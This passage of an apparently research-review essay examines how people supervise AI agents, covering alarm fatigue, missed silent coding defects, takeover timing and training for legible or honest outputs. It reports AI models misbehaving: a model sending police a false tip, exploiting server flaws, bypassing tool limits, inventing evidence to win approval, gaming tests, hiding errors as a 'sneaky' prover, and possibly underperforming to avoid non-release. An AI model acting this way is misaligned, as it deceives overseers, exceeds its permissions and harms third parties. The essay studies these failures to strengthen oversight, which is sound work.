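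Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, call the habit of ignoring alarms the "cry wolf effect". According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, false alerts can also damage a warning system's credibility with drivers and make them less likely to comply the next time. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's permission prompts may have shown a similar effect. Nearly all the prompts concerned harmless commands, and testers who had already seen many prompts refused fewer of the dangerous commands.

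Early warnings can add to the problem. The study of emergency-vehicle alerts points out that a danger may disappear after the alert, which turns the alert into a false alarm. The same thing happens when an agent fixes an error it has already flagged. In the second row of the table, 47% of the flags mark real errors. If the agent repairs half of those errors before the operator arrives, only about a quarter of the flags will seem worth the interruption.

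A detector that catches fewer errors can prevent more harm if the operator responds to more of its flags. If one detector catches 90% of harmful steps but the operator responds to only 40% of its flags, the operator responds to 36% of the harmful steps. If another catches 60% and the operator responds to 90% of its flags, the figure is 54%. These response rates are invented, but they show why developers should test the detector and the operator together.

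Making flags easier to check could also help. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey note that operators are less prone to the cry wolf effect when they have information that helps them confirm an alarm. An operator who sees "Possible error in step 212" has to go to the trace, but can check "This invoice is going to an address that isn't in your contacts" in a few seconds.

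## Will the operator notice while there is still time?

Many failures trigger no alert, so the operator has to find them in the agent's work. Supporters of the third view expect people to find more of them if the agent's behavior is easy to read and the agent pauses at the right moments. Supporters of the fourth expect people to miss them anyway, or to notice too late. A recent programming experiment measured how often people miss silent failures when they can choose how long to look, and driving experiments show what happens when people have only seconds.

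### Code that looked fine

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python functions with a coding agent. Each person completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and failed visibly in the third. The code had to pass automatic tests before participants could move on. These tests missed the silent defects but caught the visible failures, which were also explained in a comment.

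Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Once the tests passed, they chose when to move on. Even so, they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

They were also confident about the code they got wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect or failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. An operator's confidence may therefore be as poor a guide as the agent's. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the rest. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated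 themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that participants would have found the other defects by reading for five more minutes.

Programming skill helped. The six beginners resolved 17% of their defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need skills they acquire by doing the work themselves. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the overall figure of 39% would have been different with other defects.

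### Checking the wrong thing

Most participants did check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required tests, but often it could not have revealed the defect:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk that was not the real one | 5 |
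| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the defect. Even a sensible test with a canceled charge would pass. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the problem immediately, because the balance should be zero.

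These results are a problem for the third view, because the code was available to read and one good test would often have produced the evidence. An operator can find work easy to read and still not know which part deserves attention. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, but did not try, that systems could state what a passed test establishes and point out requirements that nobody has tested. In the billing task, "No test includes a refund" would have been far more useful than "All tests passed".

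### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. If visible failures generally have this effect, an occasional one might protect operators against the silent failures that follow.

In the experiment, participants could hardly overlook a visible failure, since they couldn't move on until the tests passed. But overall, encountering one did not make them better at resolving silent defects. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

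The interval between the visible failure and the silent defect seemed to matter, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think a visible failure may restore scrutiny, which then fades after a single success, but they call the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

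The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if the tasks were independent, 1 success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 41%. The range for 12 in 24 is about 29% to 71%, so the two overlap. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). On a simpler test that treats every task as separate, one more success in the smaller group would have made the difference nonsignificant. The published counts also differ by one success, because 40% of 35 tasks is 14 and the two groups contain 13.

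The pattern doesn't fit the explanation very well either. People's success rate fell to 9%, but it should have returned to about 39% if a visible failure had sharpened their attention and the effect had then worn off. Perhaps the correct task made people more trusting than they had been at the start, but six people who happened to get hard defects could also produce a rate that low. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, though with so few people that is only modest reassurance. The comparison is a reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't show how long an operator stays alert after an error.

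The comparison between rounds includes more participants. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed in a broader set of tests, so they could learn about defects they had missed. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often (in 57% of tasks, up from 42%), and they interpreted the evidence better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the rounds in the same order and everyone received feedback. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which an operator doing ordinary work might not. Still, showing operators the errors they missed seems at least as promising as showing them an error message.

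### Seconds at the wheel

To find out whether people notice trouble in time, researchers need failures that get worse while people watch, and driving simulators provide them. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people supervised a simulated car that steered itself around bends at about 18 miles per hour. A few seconds into each trial, the steering began to drift without any alert, and the driver had to notice and take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

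The intervention window in this experiment is the time the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Mole and colleagues varied it from about 2 seconds to almost 20. On average, the time remaining when drivers took over was roughly

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × window

with both times in seconds. The table applies this formula to three windows:

| Window | Time taken to respond | Time left at takeover |
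|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

Drivers took longer to respond when the window was longer, so each extra second left them with only about a third of a second more to spare. One explanation is that people act once the error they have seen adds up to a certain amount, which takes longer when the drift is gentle. Similarly, if an agent's estimates get slightly worse with each invoice, the operator has longer to step in than after a sudden mistake, but may also take longer to notice that anything is wrong. A designer shouldn't count all of the extra time as a safety margin.

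Responses also vary a lot around the averages. Mole and colleagues attributed about 61% of the variation in their predictions to the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% to differences between drivers. Choosing quick people as supervisors would therefore help less than it might seem, because people who are usually quick still respond slowly at times.

### What a warning buys

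A warning mostly saves the time people need to notice a problem. In some of Mole and colleagues' trials, drivers also listened for certain letters and pressed a button when they heard one, which took an average of 0.75 seconds. If they could respond as quickly to an alarm that sounded when the steering failed, it would save about half a second of a 2.5-second window, 2 seconds of a 5-second window and 5 seconds of a 10-second window. These figures are optimistic, because taking over a car is harder than pressing a button. But they suggest that warnings save the most time when a failure develops slowly, and the least when it is so sudden that people would notice it anyway.

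A system that recognizes its own limits can also warn the driver before it reaches them, which adds to the window. Mole and colleagues review earlier research on such takeover requests, and several of its findings limit what a warning can do:

- Drivers respond more slowly when a request is less urgent, so they use up part of any extra time they get.
- Drivers who did not expect a takeover have been about 1 second slower than those who had already experienced one.
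- In some studies of silent failures, drivers reacted within 1 or 2 seconds but took considerably longer to steady their steering.

A driver who is looking elsewhere will miss a warning that appears only as an icon. Operators of software agents are often looking elsewhere too. A flag in a browser tab behind a video call may meet the developer's definition of a visible failure, but the operator won't see it until they next open the tab.

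After noticing a flag, an agent's operator usually has more to diagnose than a driver, who can look up and see the road and the car's position on it. A sound can get the operator's attention in under a second, but it does little to speed up the diagnosis.

### What distraction costs

Listening for letters left drivers with an average of about 0.1 seconds less at takeover. This small delay matters because the drivers most at risk are those who were already slow. Mole and colleagues used their results to predict how often a driver would take over with less than half a second left, which they treated as too late to stay on the road. With a 2-second window, the predicted rate more than tripled, from 1.3% of failures without the listening task to 4.4% with it.

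Drivers in the simulator left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%, but conditions were close to ideal. The drivers were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, there was no traffic, and they met failure after failure. Mole and colleagues calculated that if surprise added 1 second to drivers' responses, the car would leave the road after more than 75% of failures on two typical British bends, with windows of 1.6 and 2.7 seconds. This is a model prediction, and the exact figure depends on how much time a driver needs to recover, but it shows how little spare time there was.

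People who delegate work to an agent are often far more distracted than those drivers. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who would give an agent a prompt, do something else, and come back to inspect the result, and another who watched YouTube while the agent worked. For these operators, the whole wait until they next look at the screen comes out of the time budget.

### People step in less and later than models

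If people notice too late, an automated reviewer might do better. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, compared people and language models as tutors. A small language model played a student working through brain teasers. The tutor saw the student's reasoning a little at a time and could interrupt once with a message. Twenty-five people and four language models did this with the same 30 puzzles:

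| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted the student | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of interruption | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interrupted a student who would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |

If the student had been an agent with an irreversible step halfway through its task, a model's typical interruption would have come before that step and a person's would have come too late. But the models had this advantage largely because they interrupted almost everyone. The student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles without help, so a tutor who always interrupted would have been right 80% of the time. Agents on most jobs fail less often. If 10 of 100 runs were failing, reviewers with the models' false-alarm rate would interrupt about 65 of the 90 sound runs, compared with 33 for reviewers with the people's rate.

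Unnecessary interruptions can also do harm. Across the brain teasers, math problems and debugging tasks that Teo and colleagues gave the models, 5.4% of interruptions turned a right answer into a wrong one, though 25.5% corrected a wrong answer.

The comparison is weaker evidence that people notice errors late. A good tutor may see a mistake and wait because students learn by struggling, a reason that doesn't apply to an operator who knows that the agent is about to send 300 emails. Teo and colleagues treat the people's restraint as a strength. Another 25 people read the student's whole attempt before deciding whether and where they would have interrupted, and on average they chose a point 63% of the way through. Since they already knew how the attempt ended, much of the first group's delay was probably deliberate.

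### Does pacing help?

Under the third view, the agent should pause before an irreversible step. A pause doesn't ensure attention, since permission prompts already pause an agent and testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved most of the dangerous commands. But that experiment involved a long series of similar prompts, whereas supporters of pacing recommend a few pauses at important moments. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest giving operators extra support after failures and at important handoffs, but they didn't test this. Neither their experiment nor those on driving and tutoring show whether a well-placed pause helps the operator of an agent.

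The autopilot experiment by Ficarella and colleagues is relevant to another kind of pacing, how often a system asks for a decision. People took an estimated quarter of a second or so longer to respond after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one, with no credible effect on accuracy. That delay matters in a cockpit but rarely when someone is reviewing an invoice. The results give designers little reason to add decisions just to keep an operator busy, although people who are free to leave the screen may lose track of the work much faster than people in a laboratory.

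The agent could also pause whenever the operator's attention drifts, but the available signals for detecting this are poor. Ficarella and colleagues used eye movements to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow, and were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch, but neither set of measurements reliably distinguished the tasks where participants resolved the defect from those where they didn't.

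Keyboard activity was more informative. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% on the others. During those pauses, they may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements. A monitor that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would interrupt some careful reviewers.

### A false tip that nobody caught

In the laboratory, someone is at least sitting at the screen. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages had a tip form.

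According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page did not contain a description of the perpetrator.

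Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable".

There were two chances to intervene. The first ended when Claude submitted the form, probably within seconds of writing the message. Only someone watching live, an automated check or a block on submitting forms could have prevented the submission. The second would have lasted until investigators acted on the tip, perhaps hours or days later. Someone who reviewed the logs every evening might have warned the police in time. An unrelated spam filter prevented the harm by keeping the tip from reaching investigators.

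The failure was silent, because the website accepted the form as it would have accepted a real tip. But anyone who read the message and knew that an AI had written it would easily have seen that it was false. With nobody reading, more explanation from the agent would not have helped, and a pause would have helped only by keeping the form unsent until somebody came.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior, including this one, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, but the false tip shows that a mild outcome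 can be partly due to luck.

Reviewing logs later can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

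People cannot supervise agents live at this scale, so the fourth view's case for automatic checks is strongest here. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it probably would not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be using the web and a police form is an ordinary web page.

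After these incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is the surest protection and is practical for a test, but it isn't an option for an agent whose job is to fill in forms on real websites. Somebody has to decide which forms that agent may submit alone, which should wait for a person, and who will be available to review them.

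### What would settle the question

To find out whether visible failures restore attention, researchers could have people supervise an agent through a long series of tasks while doing other work. Each person would encounter one silent defect, and the same set of defects would appear equally often in every group. Some people would see a visible failure immediately before the defect, others would see one with one, three or ten sound tasks in between, and a control group would see none. If a visible failure sharpens attention temporarily, the detection rate should start above the control group's and gradually return to it as the number of sound tasks in between increases. If the rate falls below the control group's, as it may have in the small group, success after a failure may make people more complacent than uninterrupted success.

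A second experiment could separate the effect of a pause from the effect of what the operator sees during it. The agent would work without pausing in one group, pause at random in another, and pause just before an irreversible step in a third. A fourth group would get the same pause as the third, plus a specific piece of evidence, such as the totals for a charge and an equal refund. If only the fourth group did better than the first, the evidence would explain the improvement, and a simple "Continue?" button would do little to help.

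Researchers would record whether people caught problems in time and how many runs they stopped when nothing was wrong, as in the proposed test of displays. Both experiments would need many more people than the six whose results suggest that vigilance fades. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 35%.

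## Does training make failures easier to spot or outputs more convincing?

People resolved only 39% of the silent defects in the Python experiment, although they could read all the code. Developers could also train the agent to produce work whose errors are easier to see. Most such training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and the ones that earn a higher reward become more likely. But clear work and convincing work can earn the same reward, so a model may learn to produce work that looks right instead of work that is easy to check.

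### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Training a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

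Their remedy was a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The verifier is much smaller, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, and stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. The prover has two roles. When its instructions tell it to be helpful, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. When they tell it to be sneaky, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round of training works as follows:

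1. The verifier learns to predict correctness from a mix of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems in both roles.
3. The verifier scores these solutions, and the prover earns a reward that depends on the score and on whether the solution fits its role.
4. Some of the new solutions go into the mix for the next verifier.

The sneaky prover is there to make the verifier harder to fool. If the verifier accepted any solution with tidy formatting, the sneaky prover would start writing tidy wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore tidiness. The helpful prover's solutions would then need a feature that is hard to reproduce in a wrong solution, such as steps that a weaker model can follow.

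The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above it gets the difference, which counts as negative if the solution doesn't fit the prover's role. For example, a helpful prover whose solution scores 2 points above average gets 2 if the solution is right and −2 if it is wrong. But a wrong solution half a point above average gets −0.5, still better than the −1 for a right solution that the verifier finds unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. Training went less well when they put correctness first, perhaps because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the math.

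Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, although no person had judged solutions during training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often.

The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one small flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the problem. People became worse at judging its solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Both provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training that made its honest work clearer also taught it to hide errors. A developer who released such a model would need to be confident that it would never take on the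 sneaky role.

The verifier's size also matters. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read provers. With one as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were again hard to read. The method also requires training problems with known answers, such as math exercises, and many of the jobs people give to agents have no known answer.

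### Separating the answer from the explanation

The readable solutions were less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the readable model's accuracy in that earlier work at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. At those rates, the model trained only on correctness makes 20 errors in 100 problems. If reviewers catch 30% of them, 14 get through. The readable model makes 40 errors, so reviewers would have to catch 65% of them to let through the same number.

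Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator, which must keep the solver's answer, then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and tries to argue convincingly for a different one.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
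| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems, so accuracy hardly changed. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. All the models were also small and old.

Nobody has yet tested whether people find the translations easier to judge. Kim and Lee saw that they became shorter and more structured, but a neat explanation of a wrong answer doesn't help a reviewer, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time. The reward is only partly designed to prevent such explanations. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to its score, while one at or below average loses a flat 2 points. Translations are compared four at a time, and the most convincing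 one always loses less than 2. The translator therefore loses less by making a wrong answer fairly convincing than by making it unconvincing.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even by a different route. That works for a math proof, which a reader can check independently, but is less suitable for an agent's report. If an agent couldn't find a ticket price and estimated one, a translator could present a clear calculation based on that price without saying it was an estimate.

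### Rewarding approval alone

Both games use known answers to decide which convincing solutions deserve a reward. Without those answers, a developer may have to rely on whether a reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Training can raise its approval rate in two ways:

| What training changes | Right answers | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
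|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| The model is right more often | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 65% | 77.5% |

If approval is the only reward, the last row scores best, even though the model is no more accurate and the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) has fallen from about 1.5 to 0.9.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found much the same pattern in practice. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model usually learns to imitate people's judgments and the language model then learns to score well with it. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The models' accuracy hardly changed after training, but people approved more of their work:

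| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward, people's error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so they would have done better by guessing.

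The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent but untruthful arguments. The programming results are especially relevant to agents. People typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the tests people tried but failed on other inputs. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, which made its failures harder to notice.

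These models were small and the reviewers had little time, but developers create the same incentive whenever they reward approval from people who can't check everything. This is why Mitchell and colleagues worry about training agents on the approvals of tired users.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding their prover only for the verifier's approval. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly. The human result again came from a pilot study with possible flaws.

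### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to say when its answer might be wrong. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model loses nothing by guessing confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the model's stated confidence:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the same as in Hathidara's reward, and the outcome is again 1 or 0. If the model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

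On questions that required combining facts from several documents, this reward produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. But the AUROC on the original questions was only 0.69, so the model's confidence was well calibrated there but much less good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

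If the penalty is too large, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose than by trying to be right. If a developer doubles the penalty, the average reward for an honest report becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.12 if it tries. It can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated but its answer is useless.

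*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained with the doubled penalty sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence by the end of training. On questions with missing evidence, its accuracy was 10% on the hardest group and 53% on the easiest, compared with 21% and 63% for a model rewarded only for correctness. With the ordinary penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model. Admitting ignorance can be helpful, but the model trained with the doubled penalty gave up on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

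Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit an operator who would rather check a run that turns out fine than miss a failure. The ordinary penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98, but under one of their alternatives it is 3.6. Such rewards tended to make models less overconfident. However, on one set of math problems, accuracy on the easiest group was 33% with this alternative, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correctness.

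Hathidara compared agents' trained confidence with a much simpler signal. In recorded runs from two kinds of text-based game and a simulated shop, training raised the confidence AUROC to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In both kinds of game, an operator would therefore have learned more from those two numbers than from the agent's stated confidence. The confidence did add some information, since it still scored between 0.63 and 0.81 after adjusting for both. Developers should check that a trained signal adds something to what operators can already see.

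### Rewarding a flag

A reward can also depend on whether the agent flags a failing run in time. The numbers below are an illustration:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run succeeds without a flag | 1 |
| A flag stops a sound run | 0.7 |
| A flag stops a failing run | 0.4 |
| The run fails and nobody notices | −1 |

Suppose a flag always stops the run, and p is the chance that the run is failing. The average rewards are

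flag: 0.7(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.7 − 0.3p

no flag: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Flagging earns more than continuing when 0.7 − 0.3p is greater than 1 − 2p, or when p is above 0.3 / 1.7, about 18%. At a 10% chance of failure, the agent earns 0.80 by continuing and 0.67 by flagging. At 30%, it earns 0.40 by continuing and 0.61 by flagging.

Success still earns more than a caught failure, so an agent that can succeed has no reason to fail on purpose and report it, but that condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose the developer raises the reward for a caught failure from 0.4 to 0.8 to encourage honesty. An agent with an even chance of success now earns an average of 0.75 by flagging the run honestly, but 0.80 by making the run fail and then flagging it. Tan and colleagues observed the same kind of trick. Preventing it requires that stopping a failing run earn no more than stopping a sound one.

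The design also depends on the developer finding failures that the agent didn't flag. If the graders miss one, the agent gets 1 instead of −1. Suppose they find 39% of such failures, the share of silent defects that people resolved in the Python experiment. The agent then gets an average of 0.22 for an unflagged failure, and flagging raises its expected reward only when the chance of failure exceeds about 63%. If the graders find only 30%, flagging never raises it. Developers can avoid this problem by planting failures in the training tasks, since they then know which runs the agent should have flagged.

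### Confessions

An agent may be more likely to admit a fault if the admission can't reduce its reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on the task therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets additional reward for admitting it.

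The confession judge can make mistakes, so the model might try to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly should still be easier than fooling the judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. Denying it afterward might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and a judge can verify that much more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. As long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

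OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but by the end of training the model still admitted nearly every failure to meet the required word counts.

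Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. The share of violations left unconfessed would be a fifth if the model broke its instructions in 22% of cases, but a twentieth if it broke them in 88%.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say so and to identify the instruction it had broken, except in a test where the model might deliberately do badly because its instructions said a high score would prevent its release. Full confessions appeared to become less common in that test, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

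Almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means operators can't rely on confessions to reveal faults the agent doesn't recognize, which include many silent failures. For example, an agent that misreads 84 euros as 48 can honestly report that it entered every amount correctly.

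A confession can also leave out a problem that none of the instructions mention. Barak and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning may reveal some of these "unknown-unknowns". In their tests, an automated monitor that saw the confession, with or without the reasoning, often did worse than one that saw only the reasoning, though it sometimes did better. They note that several of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, while confessions are meant to report wrongdoing.

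The format is also risky because the report puts a check mark or a cross next to each requirement, much like the Microsoft interface that seemed to make people more confident when they missed an error. Another limitation is that a confession comes after the answer. A system could request one before an agent's first irreversible step, while the operator still has time to act, but OpenAI tested confessions only on finished answers.

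### When self-reports cost accuracy

Some training for honest self-reports makes the model less accurate. *Spilling the Beans* (Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. The aim was to get models to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, questioning scored 0.98 with the trained models and 0 with the untrained model.

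In half of these conversations, however, the first answer is deliberately wrong, so the model learns to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured this effect in GPT-4.1 on questions that the original model could answer correctly. The model answered 48% of them wrongly after their version of the training and 43% after the original version. They report the error rate before training as 9% in their results but as essentially zero in their summary.

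They then replaced the supplied wrong answers with mistakes the model had made itself. The error rate fell to 11%, but much of the benefit disappeared too. In one test, they instructed the models to defend their answers and conceal any mistakes. The model trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the gap was only 5 points, about the same as with no training.

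Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use. They tested only one model, and their objection doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's confessions, because confession training doesn't reward wrong answers. But the objection does show that developers should measure accuracy as well as honesty, because an agent that admits twice as many errors may be making twice as many.

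### Does stated reasoning stay true?

An operator who reads an agent's trace assumes that the stated reasons are related to what the agent does, but training can weaken that connection. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the written reasoning became unreadable. Wen and colleagues rewarded convincing arguments instead, and the arguments stayed readable but included invented evidence.

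OpenAI's letter-writing example suggests that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can remain informative when training doesn't reward how that reasoning looks. The reasoning included a warning that the word counts were hard to get right and might not be exact. The letter, which was rewarded for appearing correct, gave false counts without the warning.

This is a reason to be careful about training the reasoning itself to look clear or acceptable. Kirchner and colleagues warn that doing so might teach a model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and training a separate model to turn it into an explanation people can check, which is roughly what Kim and Lee later did. Operators could then read the short explanation first and consult the original reasoning when something looked wrong.

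The evidence for this advice is indirect. None of these experiments rewarded a model's private reasoning for pleasing a reviewer and then tested whether that reasoning still reflected the causes of the model's behavior. A clear account of a run can help an operator find an error, but it doesn't establish why the agent acted that way.

### Learning from interventions

Each time an operator corrects an agent, it marks a moment when something went wrong. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used such moments in *Human Interventions as Labels* to study agents that ask unnecessary questions. In one task, the user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. There is only one such draft, but the agent asks which one the user means.

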